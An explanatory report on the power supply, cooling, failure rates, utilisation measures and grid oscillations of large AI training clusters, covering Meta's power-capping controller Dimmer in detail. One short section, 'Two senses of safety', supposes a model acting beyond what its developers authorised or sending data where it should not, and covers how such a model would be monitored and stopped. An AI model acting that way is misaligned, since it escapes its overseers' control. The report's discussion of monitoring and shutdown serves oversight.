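# Power, Cooling and Hardware Limits of AI Training Clusters, and the Safety of Running Them at Full Capacity

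## The parts of an AI training facility and what full capacity means

An AI training cluster is a large group of chips connected by a fast network so that they can work together on one training job. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. They sit in racks inside a data centre, which supplies their electricity and removes their heat. The cluster is limited by how much power the site can draw, how much heat it can remove and how often its hardware fails. Operators have strong financial reasons to run close to those limits, which raises separate safety questions about the facility and about the AI systems that run on it.

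### From the grid to the chip, and the heat back out

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, and a substation beside the buildings steps it down. It then passes through a tree of electrical devices, each with its own power limit. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes the tree in a 150 MW Meta facility. A main switchboard at the top handles about 3 MW, of which planners assign 2.7 MW to computing equipment and 0.3 MW to cooling and other machinery. Below it are smaller switchboards, then panels that supply up to 197.5 kW each. A rack of 36 GPUs has a budget of about 49 kW, so one panel can feed only three or four racks. Inside the rack, power supply units convert alternating current to direct current, and the GPUs use by far the largest share of the power. Each device's limit applies to the combined load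 of everything below it, so a rack under a fully loaded panel cannot draw more power even if the site as a whole has power to spare.

Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) note in *From Barrier to Bridge* that modern sites have battery banks and multi-megawatt inverters. In an outage, the batteries carry the load for the short time that backup generators, usually diesel, need to start.

Almost all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as the chip produces it. The GPUs in Meta's racks can draw up to 1.2 kW each, which is too much for air alone to cool. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and at most large sites chillers or cooling towers then release it outside the building. Meta's halls were designed for air cooling and have no chilled-water supply, so two extra racks beside each compute rack transfer the heat from the liquid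 to the room's air.

Cooling also needs power, and more of it in summer. IT power is what the computing equipment uses, while total facility power includes cooling and everything else on the site. Epoch AI is a research institute that publishes a large public dataset of AI data centres. Where it has no better evidence, its *Methodology* assumes that total facility power at peak is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others. A site with 1,000 MW of computing equipment would then need between 1,200 and 1,400 MW at peak.

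### How one chip holds up the rest

In synchronous training, all chips compute, exchange results and wait for one another at every step. Each group of chips runs its own slice of the training data forward through a copy of the model to get predictions, then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. The groups average these proposed changes (the gradients) over the network so that every copy of the model stays identical, and the next step begins only after they finish. When a model is large, each copy is split across many chips, which must also exchange partial results several times within a step.

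Each step therefore lasts as long as the slowest chip needs. If chip *i* needs a time *t*ᵢ for its share, the step takes the maximum of all the *t*ᵢ, plus any part of the exchange that does not overlap with computing. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement from Amazon's clusters in which a GPU's clock fell from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz as the chip warmed from 50°C to 77°C. On work that depends purely on clock speed, that chip needs 1.4 times as long. In a job of 10,000 chips, the other 9,999 would then spend nearly 30 per cent of every step waiting for it. The real loss is smaller where memory or the network takes up part of the step, but the other chips still have to wait.

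A chip that fails outright stops the job, because the exchange can't finish without it. Operators then remove the faulty node (a server, often with eight GPUs), bring in a spare, and restart every chip from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of the run. All work since that checkpoint is lost. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, every chip in the job loses an average of 15 minutes of work per failure, plus the time the restart takes. Unexpected interruptions came about every three hours in Meta's Llama 3 run, according to figures cited in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026).

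### What "full" can mean

People who speak of a cluster at full capacity may mean any of four things, and the differences between them are large.

Grid planners and investors usually mean power when they talk about capacity. That power may be under contract, available on site, or actually in use. OpenAI announced that it had reached 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States, but 3 GW of that came from contracts from the preceding 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Those contracts don't show how much power is being drawn.

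People who run the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, consider a cluster full when every chip is assigned, even if the chips are doing very little work. On a cluster where each job had exclusive use of its GPUs, *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half the jobs used less than 5 per cent of the chips' compute units on average. That cluster ran many small, varied jobs, so the figure should not be applied to a single giant training run. But the gap between assigning a chip and using it is general, and *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) likewise argues that a higher allocation rate need not mean that the jobs get more done.

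Dashboards mostly show a third quantity, "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time, over a sampling period of a second or less, in which one or more kernels (small programs on the GPU) were running. A single kernel using a small part of the chip can therefore produce a reading of 100 per cent. A GPU waiting for a slower one often keeps a communication kernel running, so it counts as busy. In production, Liu and colleagues found that nodes drawing 10 to 15 per cent less power than the cluster average did noticeably less arithmetic, although their utilisation and clock readings looked normal.

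Engineers who care about training speed use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), where FLOPs are floating-point operations, the elementary steps of the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ (peak operations per second of the hardware)

A token is a fragment of text, about a word or less. Training a transformer, the standard design of language models, takes roughly 6P + 12·L·d·s operations per token, where P is the number of parameters, L the number of layers, d the width and s the sequence length. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and the backward pass requires about twice as many operations, which gives 2 × 3. If the second term is ignored, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token.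 A thousand chips that can each do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak of an NVIDIA H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, could therefore process at most 3.3 million tokens a second. If the run processes 1.33 million, its MFU is 40 per cent.

That would be a respectable result. The same guide gives 40 per cent as the mark to beat, and attributes the shortfall to time spent on communication and to "pipeline bubbles", the gaps in which chips that hold a model's later layers wait for the earlier layers to finish. An MFU of 40 per cent does not mean that 60 per cent of the chips are idle.

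To compare the measures, suppose one job reserves those thousand chips for a whole day in a hall with a 2 MW supply contract. The chips are idle for 1.2 hours during restarts and checkpoint writes, and spend another 1.2 hours repeating work lost to failures. They run at 40 per cent MFU for the remaining 21.6 hours, and the hall draws 1.7 MW on average.

| Sense of "full" | Value for the day |
|---|---|
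| Chips allocated to a job | 100% |
| Chips busy (a kernel running) | 95% |
| Contracted power drawn | 85% |
| Arithmetic capacity that went into lasting progress | 36% |

A cluster can have every chip assigned to a job and still leave nearly two thirds of its theoretical computing capacity unused. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's method of measuring this, which multiplies three fractions: the share of chip time in which a job has all its chips at once, the share of that time in which it makes progress that a checkpoint preserves, and the program's speed as a fraction of the hardware's theoretical maximum. With invented values of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.40, the result is 0.36. On Google's own fleet the first fraction was above 95 per cent for jobs of every size, so almost all the room for improvement was in the other two.

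Press reports sometimes confuse these measures. The Information reported, from an internal memo, that Elon Musk's company xAI had an MFU of about 11 per cent on some 500,000 GPUs. A researcher at a rival called that very low, though most competitors struggled to pass 40 per cent. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* converted the figure to the equivalent of 60,000 working chips. But an MFU of 11 per cent can come from idle chips, from busy chips running inefficient code, or from both, and the electricity bill may be much the same in the last two cases.

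A steady, high power draw also does not establish that the chips are doing much useful work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes GPUs that do almost no useful work in the middle of a job but still consume a non-trivial share of the cluster's energy. It warns against using a cluster's utilisation as a stand-in for its power draw.

### Redundancy and headroom

Engineers write N for the number of units a load needs. If a hall needs four cooling units, N is four. An N+1 design has five, so any one can fail or be taken out for service. A 2N design has eight, in two separate sets of four, so a whole set can fail. The same notation applies to switchboards, batteries, generators and computing nodes. The cluster that Lablup studied had 60 nodes for training and 3 spares, or N+3.

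In a 2N power system, each side normally carries half of what it could, so a hall can be full while every switchboard in it runs at 50 per cent. The unused half of each side's capacity is reserved so that one side can carry the whole load if the other fails. An operator who uses it to power more chips gives up that redundancy.

Headroom is the difference between what a device or site can safely supply and what is drawn from it. It allows for a hot afternoon or a surge in demand, whereas redundancy covers the loss of a unit. Ardestani and colleagues plan more cautiously, subtracting the power budgeted for the racks under a device rather than the power those racks are drawing.

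Data centres often used to have enough backup generators to carry their full peak load, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity sometimes falls well short of the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI facilities. This is probably because a training run can resume from a checkpoint after an outage, whereas a bank's payment system has to stay running.

### The largest sites, and the price of idleness

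Before the AI boom, a data centre typically drew less than 100 MW, according to Bashir and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November 2026, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in operation. xAI's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity, about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

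These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. They also describe how much power a site *can* draw, and a site is not the same as a training cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre even if no network joins them, and one site may run many jobs for several customers.

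Operators are reluctant to leave any of this equipment idle because it costs so much. Epoch AI's model puts capital costs at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A site the size of New Carlisle would therefore cost about $39 billion, and each percentage point of unused capacity would tie up nearly $400 million. Ardestani and colleagues add that the electricity bill is small next to the cost of buildings and chips, so they treat saving power as a secondary aim. Leaving available power unused is the bigger problem, because it means fewer chips running while rivals are building more.

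Google deliberately keeps some machines underused so that urgent jobs can start without displacing others. Wongpanich and colleagues also warn that hardware run at its limits overheats, fails more often and performs less predictably, so the harm from the last few per cent of utilisation may outweigh the benefit.

### Two senses of safety

That warning concerns plant safety, that is, whether the facility injures people, damages its own equipment or disturbs the grid. Engineering papers on data centres generally mean this by "safe operation", and for Ardestani and colleagues it is largely a matter of keeping the load below the point at which circuit breakers trip. The safety of AI systems concerns what the models do, since a model might act outside what its developers authorised or help someone to cause harm. Neither kind of safety implies the other, so a well-maintained facility can still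 run a dangerous model.

The two overlap in the control room, most clearly in monitoring. Liu and colleagues' system for finding slow nodes tracks clock speed, temperature, power and network traffic. Anyone trying to learn what kind of job a cluster was running would want much the same telemetry, the measurements that equipment reports automatically.

Incident response overlaps as well, because a burst of unexpected traffic may come from a broken network adapter or from a program sending data where it should not. A technician who assumes the adapter is broken and resets the node may destroy evidence that a program was responsible.

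A cluster has only one set of breakers, network switches and scheduler commands that can stop it, and engineers put them there mainly to protect equipment and manage jobs. Using them to stop a model also brings their side effects, from the loss of work since the last checkpoint to a sudden drop in load on the grid.

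## Fitting a cluster into a fixed power supply

Meta had to plan its 150 MW site 6 to 12 months before NVIDIA's GB200 chips became generally available. The power supply was fixed, so the main decision was how many chips to connect to it. Meta capped each chip's power draw well below the 1,200 W maximum and used the freed power to install more chips. The cautious method would have been to divide the supply by the most that each chip and its share of the other equipment could ever draw.

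### More chips at lower power

Ardestani and colleagues write the throughput of the whole cluster as

T(p) = N(p) × f(p)

where p is the power limit per chip, f(p) is the performance of one chip at that limit, and N(p) is the number of chips that fit. A lower limit makes each chip slower but leaves room for more of them, so planners look for the value of p that makes the product largest. The number that fit is

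N(p) = P ÷ g(p)

where P is the site's budget for computing equipment and g(p) is the power that planners set aside per chip. That includes the chip's own limit and its share of the processors, fans and network switches, less about 10 per cent because the components rarely all peak together. (The paper's formula for g(p) divides by 0.9 where its rack budget multiplies by roughly that amount. The slip does not affect the best value of p, because a constant factor scales every setting alike.)

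Combining the two formulas gives T(p) = P × f(p) ÷ g(p). With P fixed, the best limit is the one with the most performance per watt, counting the overheads as well as the chip. Raising the limit by a watt increases performance by a larger percentage than it increases the power set aside when the limit is below that point, and by a smaller percentage when it is above.

In Meta's simulations, cutting each chip's power limit by 16.7 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,000 W, reduced its performance by only 5 per cent. Cutting the limit by 25 per cent, to 900 W, reduced performance by 12 per cent. The whole cluster did 9 per cent more work at 1,000 W than at 1,200 W, and 6 per cent more at 900 W, so its output peaked somewhere near 1,000 W. Because each chip was 5 per cent slower at 1,000 W, the 9 per cent gain implies that the cluster had about 15 per cent more chips. Chip power alone would have allowed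 20 per cent more, but each extra chip also needs power for its share of the other equipment in the rack.

Performance falls slowly at first as power is reduced, because the chip spends only part of a training step on the arithmetic that needs the most power. It also spends time moving data to and from its memory, which was as fast at 1,000 W as at 1,200 W but 15 per cent slower at 800 W. The time spent exchanging results over the network hardly depends on the chip's power.

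Meta chose 960 W, or 80 per cent of the maximum. The paper compares that setting with full power, taking an older NVIDIA chip, the H100, as the unit of performance:

| Power limit per chip | 960 W | 1,200 W |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that fit | 86,000 | 74,000 |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Total, in H100 equivalents | 206,400 | 185,000 |

The lower power limit allows 16 per cent more chips, each 4 per cent slower, for about 11 per cent more total throughput. Meta installed only about 83,000 chips because of other constraints, such as the number of ports on the network switches. By the table's figures, 83,000 chips at 960 W would have about 8 per cent more throughput than 74,000 at full power, so those constraints reduced the planned gain by roughly a third.

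The gain also belongs to the cluster as a whole. A customer who rents a fixed number of chips gets slower chips.

Meta's performance curve came from simulations of mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Measurements on real hardware support its general shape. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 25 training jobs on up to 32 NVIDIA H200 chips, running each job at several power limits between 200 and 700 W, for 131 runs in all. They divided each percentage cut in power by the percentage loss of throughput, then averaged the results for each job. Every job scored above 1, which means that, on average, throughput fell by a smaller percentage than power. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and 1.43 for training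 mixture-of-experts models from scratch.

A score of 1.27 means that a 20 per cent cut in power reduces throughput by about 16 per cent, far more than the 4 per cent in Meta's table. Part of the gap probably arises because the H200 tests cut power to less than a third of full power. Colangelo and colleagues also counted the power that chips drew, whereas Meta counted the power they were allowed to draw. A chip that seldom reaches its limit loses little throughput when the limit is lowered, but the planner can still assign the freed allowance to another chip. The tests were small, and the authors work for Emerald AI, which works to make data centres' power use flexible.

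### Betting that not everything peaks at once

Oversubscription means connecting equipment whose combined rated demand exceeds the supply, on the expectation that it will not all peak at once. *nvPAX* (Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky, 2026) gives the example of data halls with a combined capacity of 12 MW on a 10 MW feed. In an older Facebook design, a main switchboard rated at 2.5 MW supplied up to four smaller boards of 1.25 MW each, or 5 MW in all. This kind of oversubscription is fairly harmless if the racks' planned load stays within 2.5 MW. It mainly gives planners more choice about where to put the racks.

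Meta budgets about 49 kW for a rack that could draw about 72 kW if every component ran at its maximum. It also raised the planned computing load for each main switchboard from 2.5 to 2.7 MW. Across the site's 60 main switchboards, this raised the planned load from 150 to 162 MW, an increase that matches the 8 per cent oversubscription the paper lists for the GB200 racks.

It is often reasonable to budget less power for servers than their rated maximum. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites tests in which servers rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW during training. Web services give planners a further margin because their servers are busy at different moments. In *Dynamo*, Wu, Deng and colleagues recorded the power of some 30,000 Facebook servers every three seconds for more than six months. In 99 per cent of minutes, power varied by no more than 31.6 per cent for a single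 rack and 3.3 per cent for a main switchboard, where peaks in some racks coincide with dips in others.

This averaging is much weaker in a large training job, because its chips start and finish each step together. A study of cloud clusters cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found room for only about 3 per cent oversubscription in training, against about 21 per cent in inference, where finished models answer users. *Lit Silicon* (2025) also reports that training uses nearly all the power set aside for it. Meta found, though, that its chips' peaks differ by milliseconds even within one job, which smooths the total a little. The company runs software to fill the dips between peaks.

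Other operators have reported gains from oversubscription on general cloud work. According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), Google's system increased oversubscription by 9 to 25 per cent by slowing batch jobs, which have no user waiting for them. Microsoft raised the safe level for its Azure cloud from about 6 to about 12 per cent by identifying which customers' virtual machines could tolerate slowing. Both companies could slow their less urgent work. A cluster devoted to one training run has little such work, so these percentages are a poor guide to what it could achieve.

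### Power that the chips cannot reach

Engineers call spare power under one switchboard "stranded" when the racks that could use it are under another.

Ardestani and colleagues counted every rack at its full power budget and found that the main switchboards had about 160 kW of headroom on average, but 13 per cent of the 60 boards had less than 50 kW. Headroom varied because of where the racks were placed and the mix of GPU, network, cooling and support racks under each board. Meta estimates that this imbalance strands between 5 and 10 per cent of the power.

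In synchronous training, the switchboards with the least spare power matter most. If Meta raised the limit only under the others, the chips there would finish early and wait for the rest, so every switchboard needs enough headroom for the increase. With about 1,400 chips under each main switchboard, 50 kW comes to only 36 W per chip.

Meta can move some support servers away from the switchboards with the least spare power, but moving GPU racks is impractical because technicians would have to re-lay much of the optical fibre. Meta's scheduler accounts only for the network when it places jobs, and Ardestani and colleagues suggest that future schedulers should also account for the power tree.

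Headroom shrinks further in summer because cooling uses more power, and each extra kilowatt it draws from the shared main switchboards leaves one less for chips. Meta's records for the first ten months of 2025 show that the cooling load briefly exceeded the planned amount on hot days.

Cooling needs less power in cooler months, which leaves some of the supply unused. NVIDIA recommends designing sites so that computers can use the power reserved for cooling in the hottest hour when the weather is cooler. A site that does this needs a dependable way to return that power to the cooling system when the weather warms.

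### How long a breaker waits

A circuit breaker does not trip the moment its load passes the limit. It trips after a delay that depends on the size of the overload, and small overloads can last for many minutes. Wu and colleagues measured the delays on Facebook's equipment, and Ardestani and colleagues give further values for main switchboards:

| Device | Load above its limit | Approximate time to trip |
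|---|---|---|
| Panel feeding a few racks | 10% | 17 minutes |
| Panel feeding a few racks | 40% | 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 5% | as little as 2 minutes |
| Main switchboard | 15% | 60 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 20% | 45 seconds |
| Main switchboard | 100% | 30 seconds |

The main switchboards tolerate the least overload, and a trip there causes the most disruption. It would cut power to about 1,400 chips and stop any synchronous job that used them. But even a large overload leaves about half a minute for software to reduce the load, and Meta's system depends on that interval.

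The delay also lets planners ignore very short peaks. A surge of a few milliseconds will not trip a breaker if the average over the following seconds stays within the limit. Meta therefore needed an accurate measure of average power, which its rack sensors did not provide.

### Spending the margin in the sensors

Each rack's power supply units report how much power they draw. Meta checked these readings against an oscilloscope on a rack's input and against sensors in the panels upstream. The rack readings were consistently too high, probably in part because the units' designers wanted to avoid reporting too little. To correct the bias, Meta takes the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the highest one. That value closely matched the panel sensors' readings.

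Engineers then ran a test model on the finished cluster. With the corrected readings, they found they could raise the limit from 960 to 1,020 W while keeping a rack's measured power close to its budget. The change improved performance by an estimated 2 to 3 per cent.

An extra 60 W per chip adds about 83 kW to the load on each main switchboard, which is more than the planned headroom on some of them. The increase is safe only if the racks draw less than their budgets, as Meta's measurements indicated. The overstated readings had created a hidden safety margin, and correcting them let Meta use it. Some switchboards could exceed their limits if a later model kept the chips busier than the test model did.

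### Dimmer, step by step

Meta manages that risk with Dimmer, a control system that lowers the chips' power limits when a panel or switchboard nears its own limit. Training can continue at a slightly lower speed because Dimmer makes smaller reductions than older systems, which often cut power sharply or stopped jobs altogether.

1. Dimmer records the power of each electrical device every second, according to Ardestani and colleagues. They also state that the polling system behind it reads critical equipment every three seconds at most, so some of the one-second values may repeat an earlier reading.
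2. It averages the readings over seven seconds, so that a brief surge does not trigger a reduction.
3. If the average approaches 97 per cent of the device's limit, it calculates how much power it must recover. For a 3 MW switchboard, the trigger is 2.91 MW.
4. It sorts the jobs under that device by priority, which depends on their size, and starts with the lowest. Large training runs come last because slowing a few of their chips would hold up thousands of others.
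5. Within a priority group, it spreads the reduction evenly over the servers and sets new chip limits in steps of 10 W, down to a fixed minimum. If that does not recover enough power, it moves on to the next group.
6. The servers apply the new limits in less than a second. The reductions stay in force until a timer runs out, and Dimmer then restores the normal limit.

Spreading the reduction evenly matters because a synchronous job runs only as fast as its slowest chips. Suppose Dimmer has to recover 10 kW from a job of 1,000 chips. Taking 10 W from each chip would barely slow the job. If it instead took 100 W from each of 100 chips, it would recover the same power directly, but the other 900 would wait for them at every step. Those 900 would also draw less power while they waited, so the site would lose more computing than the overload required.

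The system seems fast enough for the breakers in the table above. It would respond in less than 16 seconds, counting three seconds until the next reading, a rare 4.5-second delay in delivering it, seven seconds of averaging and one second to apply the limit. A main switchboard with a 20 per cent overload would trip after about 45 seconds. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that POLCA, an earlier system for inference clusters, allowed 40 seconds for a command to take effect. That would leave almost no time for measurement. The paper also notes that current chips respond far faster.

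In one test, Ardestani and colleagues artificially lowered one device's limit by 22 per cent and, at the same moment, started a power-hungry, high-priority job on some of the servers under one panel. The job ran for a minute while other work continued. Dimmer cut the power limit of chips in low-priority jobs to the minimum, and the average power of those servers fell by about 7 per cent. Dimmer kept the chips at the minimum for six minutes after the surge ended, then restored the limit of 1,020 W.

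The test shows that Dimmer can find the right servers, slow them and let them recover. But slowing the low-priority chips as far as Dimmer could saved only 7 per cent of their servers' power. The published result covers only those servers, not the whole panel, so it is unclear how much safety margin was left. A one-minute test on one panel is also weak evidence of how Dimmer would handle a surge across a whole building.

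### When the controller fails

Facebook's earlier system, Dynamo, reduced power only as an emergency measure. When the load reached 99 per cent of a breaker's limit, Dynamo slowed servers to bring it down to 95 per cent. Wu and colleagues credit it with preventing 18 potential outages in six months. In one case, traffic returned to an Iowa data centre after a failure and pushed the load on a switchboard to 1.3 times its normal daily peak. Dynamo slowed three rows of servers and kept the switchboard within its limit.

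When some servers failed to report their power, Dynamo estimated it from similar machines nearby. If more than 20 per cent failed to report, it rejected the total, left the servers alone and called a human operator. Leaving them alone was sensible when they would usually stay within the limits without help. A backup controller stood ready in another location.

Dimmer makes power reductions a normal part of operation, so losing the controller is more dangerous. Meta's controller therefore sends every server a regular signal, called a heartbeat. A server that stops receiving it automatically returns to a lower power limit that is safe across the whole site, even if the network between the controller and the servers has failed. However, a network fault affecting a few servers can slow a large training run. The account gives no figure for how long a server waits before it reverts, which has to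 be shorter than the time the breaker takes to trip.

The heartbeat protects against a controller that stops, but not against one that receives wrong readings. If a sensor read 8 per cent too low, a switchboard at 105 per cent of its limit would appear to be at 96.6 per cent, just below Dimmer's trigger. The switchboard could then trip within two minutes while every server still received its heartbeat. Comparing independent sensors would catch many such errors. Meta has readings from both racks and panels, and Wu and colleagues used the breakers' slower readings to check the totals from their servers.

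Another design, nvPAX, sets the chips' power limits so that they never add up to more than any device feeding them can supply. This means it doesn't have to react quickly to every surge. Sivan and colleagues developed it at NVIDIA and Tel Aviv University. The software recalculates the limits at regular intervals, for example every 30 seconds, and gives more power to the chips that need it. If demand jumps between calculations, the chips run more slowly until the next one, but the switchboard stays within its limit as long as the chips obey theirs. A sudden loss of supply could still cause an overload before the next calculation. In a simulation based on power records from more than 12,000 H100 chips, nvPAX met an average of 98.92 per cent of the power requested. It has not yet shown the same result while controlling a live cluster.

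NVIDIA also offers a commercial version of dynamic power sharing, DSX MaxLPS, and projects that the system could fit up to 40 per cent more of its coming Rubin chips into the same power supply. The tests behind that figure used inference. NVIDIA acknowledges that testing on Rubin is still in progress and that sites with a lot of training will start with fewer racks. The control software is a preview and responds to emergencies only on a "best-effort" basis. NVIDIA has an interest in a high figure because it sells the chips.

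These projects make Meta's general approach more credible, but they can't confirm its numbers. Ardestani and colleagues believe their paper is the first to describe power management at a large AI site from planning to daily operation. They are Meta employees writing about their own system, and some of the reported gains come from simulation.

By their count, choosing a lower limit and installing more chips increased the cluster's throughput by about 10 per cent, raising the limit to 1,020 W added about 2 per cent, and Dimmer added roughly another 2 per cent. The largest gain comes from a fixed setting. The last few per cent depend on accurate sensors, working software and a network that delivers commands in time.

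That dependence may grow if planners use dynamic control to install still more chips at the next site, as the paper suggests they could. With more chips on the same supply, each chip would need a lower safe fallback limit, and every lost heartbeat would slow training more.

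## Power swings when thousands of chips work in step

Dimmer averages power over seven seconds, which suits circuit breakers but smooths out changes in power within a training step. A step often lasts only a few seconds, during which a cluster's power can fall steeply and rise again. These swings are unlikely to trip a breaker, but they can wear out generators and batteries and, at certain frequencies, set off oscillations across a regional grid.

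### Why the dips coincide

During the forward and backward passes, a chip's arithmetic units are busy and it draws close to its rated maximum, which is 700 W for an NVIDIA H100. When the chips then exchange gradients, those units do little work, and each chip's power can fall towards its idle level of about 100 W. Every chip returns to full power when the next step begins.

In synchronous training, the chips' dips in power coincide, so the combined swing of 100,000 chips approaches 100,000 times that of one chip. If the chips fluctuated independently, the combined swing would typically be about 316 times that of one chip, because independent variations add up as the square root of their number.

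How far power falls depends on the job. Software that overlaps communication with computing makes the dips shallower, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes an average drop of 30 per cent. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop for an H100 at 80 per cent and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW. Checkpoints, when the cluster saves its state, cause longer dips. Power drops steeply and shoots up again tens of seconds later, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026). Inference does not produce similar patterns.

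Measurements confirm that the swings are large. *Balance of power*, by Google engineers Gan and Ranganathan (2025), reports swings of tens of megawatts on the company's clusters used only for machine learning. The swings could repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA (2025), includes a power trace from a large H100 training job. Most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second.

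The swings also show up on the grid outside the data center. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a research review, describes a year of precisely timed grid measurements from the American utility Dominion. The measurements showed an oscillation of about 0.40 Hz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. AI training caused it, though observers first mistook it for a grid stability problem.

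### The size of the swing

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) calculates the largest power swing that a cluster of H100s could produce. Each chip's power alternates between 100 and 700 W, a change of 600 W. About a tenth of the electricity is lost between the grid and the chip, so grid power changes by 600 ÷ 0.9 = 667 W per chip. With 100,000 chips, the load on the grid alternates between 11.1 and 77.8 MW, a swing of 66.7 MW.

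The next step is to find how much of that swing occurs at each frequency, because a grid responds much more strongly to some frequencies than to others. A load that switches between two levels is equivalent to a steady load plus a series of sine waves. The main one has the same frequency as the training steps, and the others, called harmonics, have two, three or more times that frequency. If computing fills a fraction *d* of each step, the main sine wave has an amplitude per chip of

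a = (2/π) × 667 W × sin(πd)

For *d* = 0.8, this gives an amplitude of about 249 W per chip, or 24.9 MW for the cluster. Amplitude is the distance from the middle of the wave to its peak, so this component swings by about 50 MW from trough to peak. The amplitude is largest, at 424 W per chip, when computing and communication take equal time (*d* = 0.5). A job that spends longer communicating can therefore disturb the grid more while using less energy.

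These figures are upper limits, because real chips seldom fall all the way to idle and small differences in step length spread the swing over neighbouring frequencies. With Ko and Zhu's 30 per cent drop, each figure would be about a third as large.

### Resonance between regions

All the generators on a grid turn in step, and the lines between regions act somewhat like springs. If the generators in one region get slightly ahead, they send more power to another region, and the extra load slows them until they overshoot and fall behind. These inter-area oscillations usually have frequencies of 0.1 to 0.7 Hz, and they normally die away because the grid has some damping.

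A load that rises and falls at the frequency of one of the grid's natural oscillations adds energy to that oscillation in every cycle. The oscillation grows until damping removes energy as fast as the load supplies it. Training steps of one to ten seconds produce power swings at 0.1 to 1 Hz, which covers the whole range of inter-area oscillations. At resonance, the grid's response is 1/(2ζ) times its response to an equal swing at a much lower frequency, where ζ is the damping ratio. With 3 per cent damping, the factor is 16.7.

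Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to a standard test model of the New England grid, which naturally oscillates against New York at 0.6 Hz. A job with steps of 1.67 seconds would match that frequency. With 3 per cent damping, the cluster's 24.9 MW would cause a 266 MW swing on the lines between the two regions. Grid frequency near the cluster would vary by 0.075 Hz in each direction, and the variation would exceed the study's limit of 0.05 Hz less than ten seconds after the job began.

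The largest cluster that stays within the limit at resonance is

N = 8π·E·Δf·ζ·f ÷ (B²·F·a)

where E is a measure of the energy stored in the two regions' spinning generators (18.06 GW-seconds), Δf is the permitted deviation (0.05 Hz), and f is the frequency of the natural oscillation (0.6 Hz). B is the other region's share of the stored energy (0.639), F is the grid's normal frequency (60 Hz), and a is the 249 W per chip from above. The limit is 66,900 chips with 3 per cent damping, 111,500 with 5 per cent and 222,900 with 10 per cent. The 100,000-chip cluster therefore exceeds it only when damping is light.

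Lengthening the step from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds would cut the deviation by a factor of 7.4 without any new hardware. Engineers can do this by changing the batch size or by letting each chip process several batches before the exchange, though either change may slow training. They also have to keep the harmonics of the new step frequency away from 0.6 Hz. Steps of about 3.3 seconds, for example, would bring back the problem because their second harmonic falls at that frequency.

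The paper notes that the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, has natural oscillations at 0.16 to 0.32 Hz, which match training steps of 3.1 to 6.3 seconds. It estimates that the limits at these frequencies are about a third of those in the example. But that estimate uses the stored energy of the small test grid. In the formula, the limit is proportional to stored energy, and the real grid has far more spinning machinery, so it should tolerate a much larger cluster than the estimate suggests.

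Such oscillations can travel long distances. In January 2019, a faulty generator in Florida produced swings of about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz, which reached New England at about 50 MW and lasted 18 minutes. Jensen and colleagues write that the event damaged generators hundreds of miles away, but Choukse and colleagues report that it caused no serious disruption. The swings in Florida were about eight times as large as the main sine wave in the 100,000-chip example.

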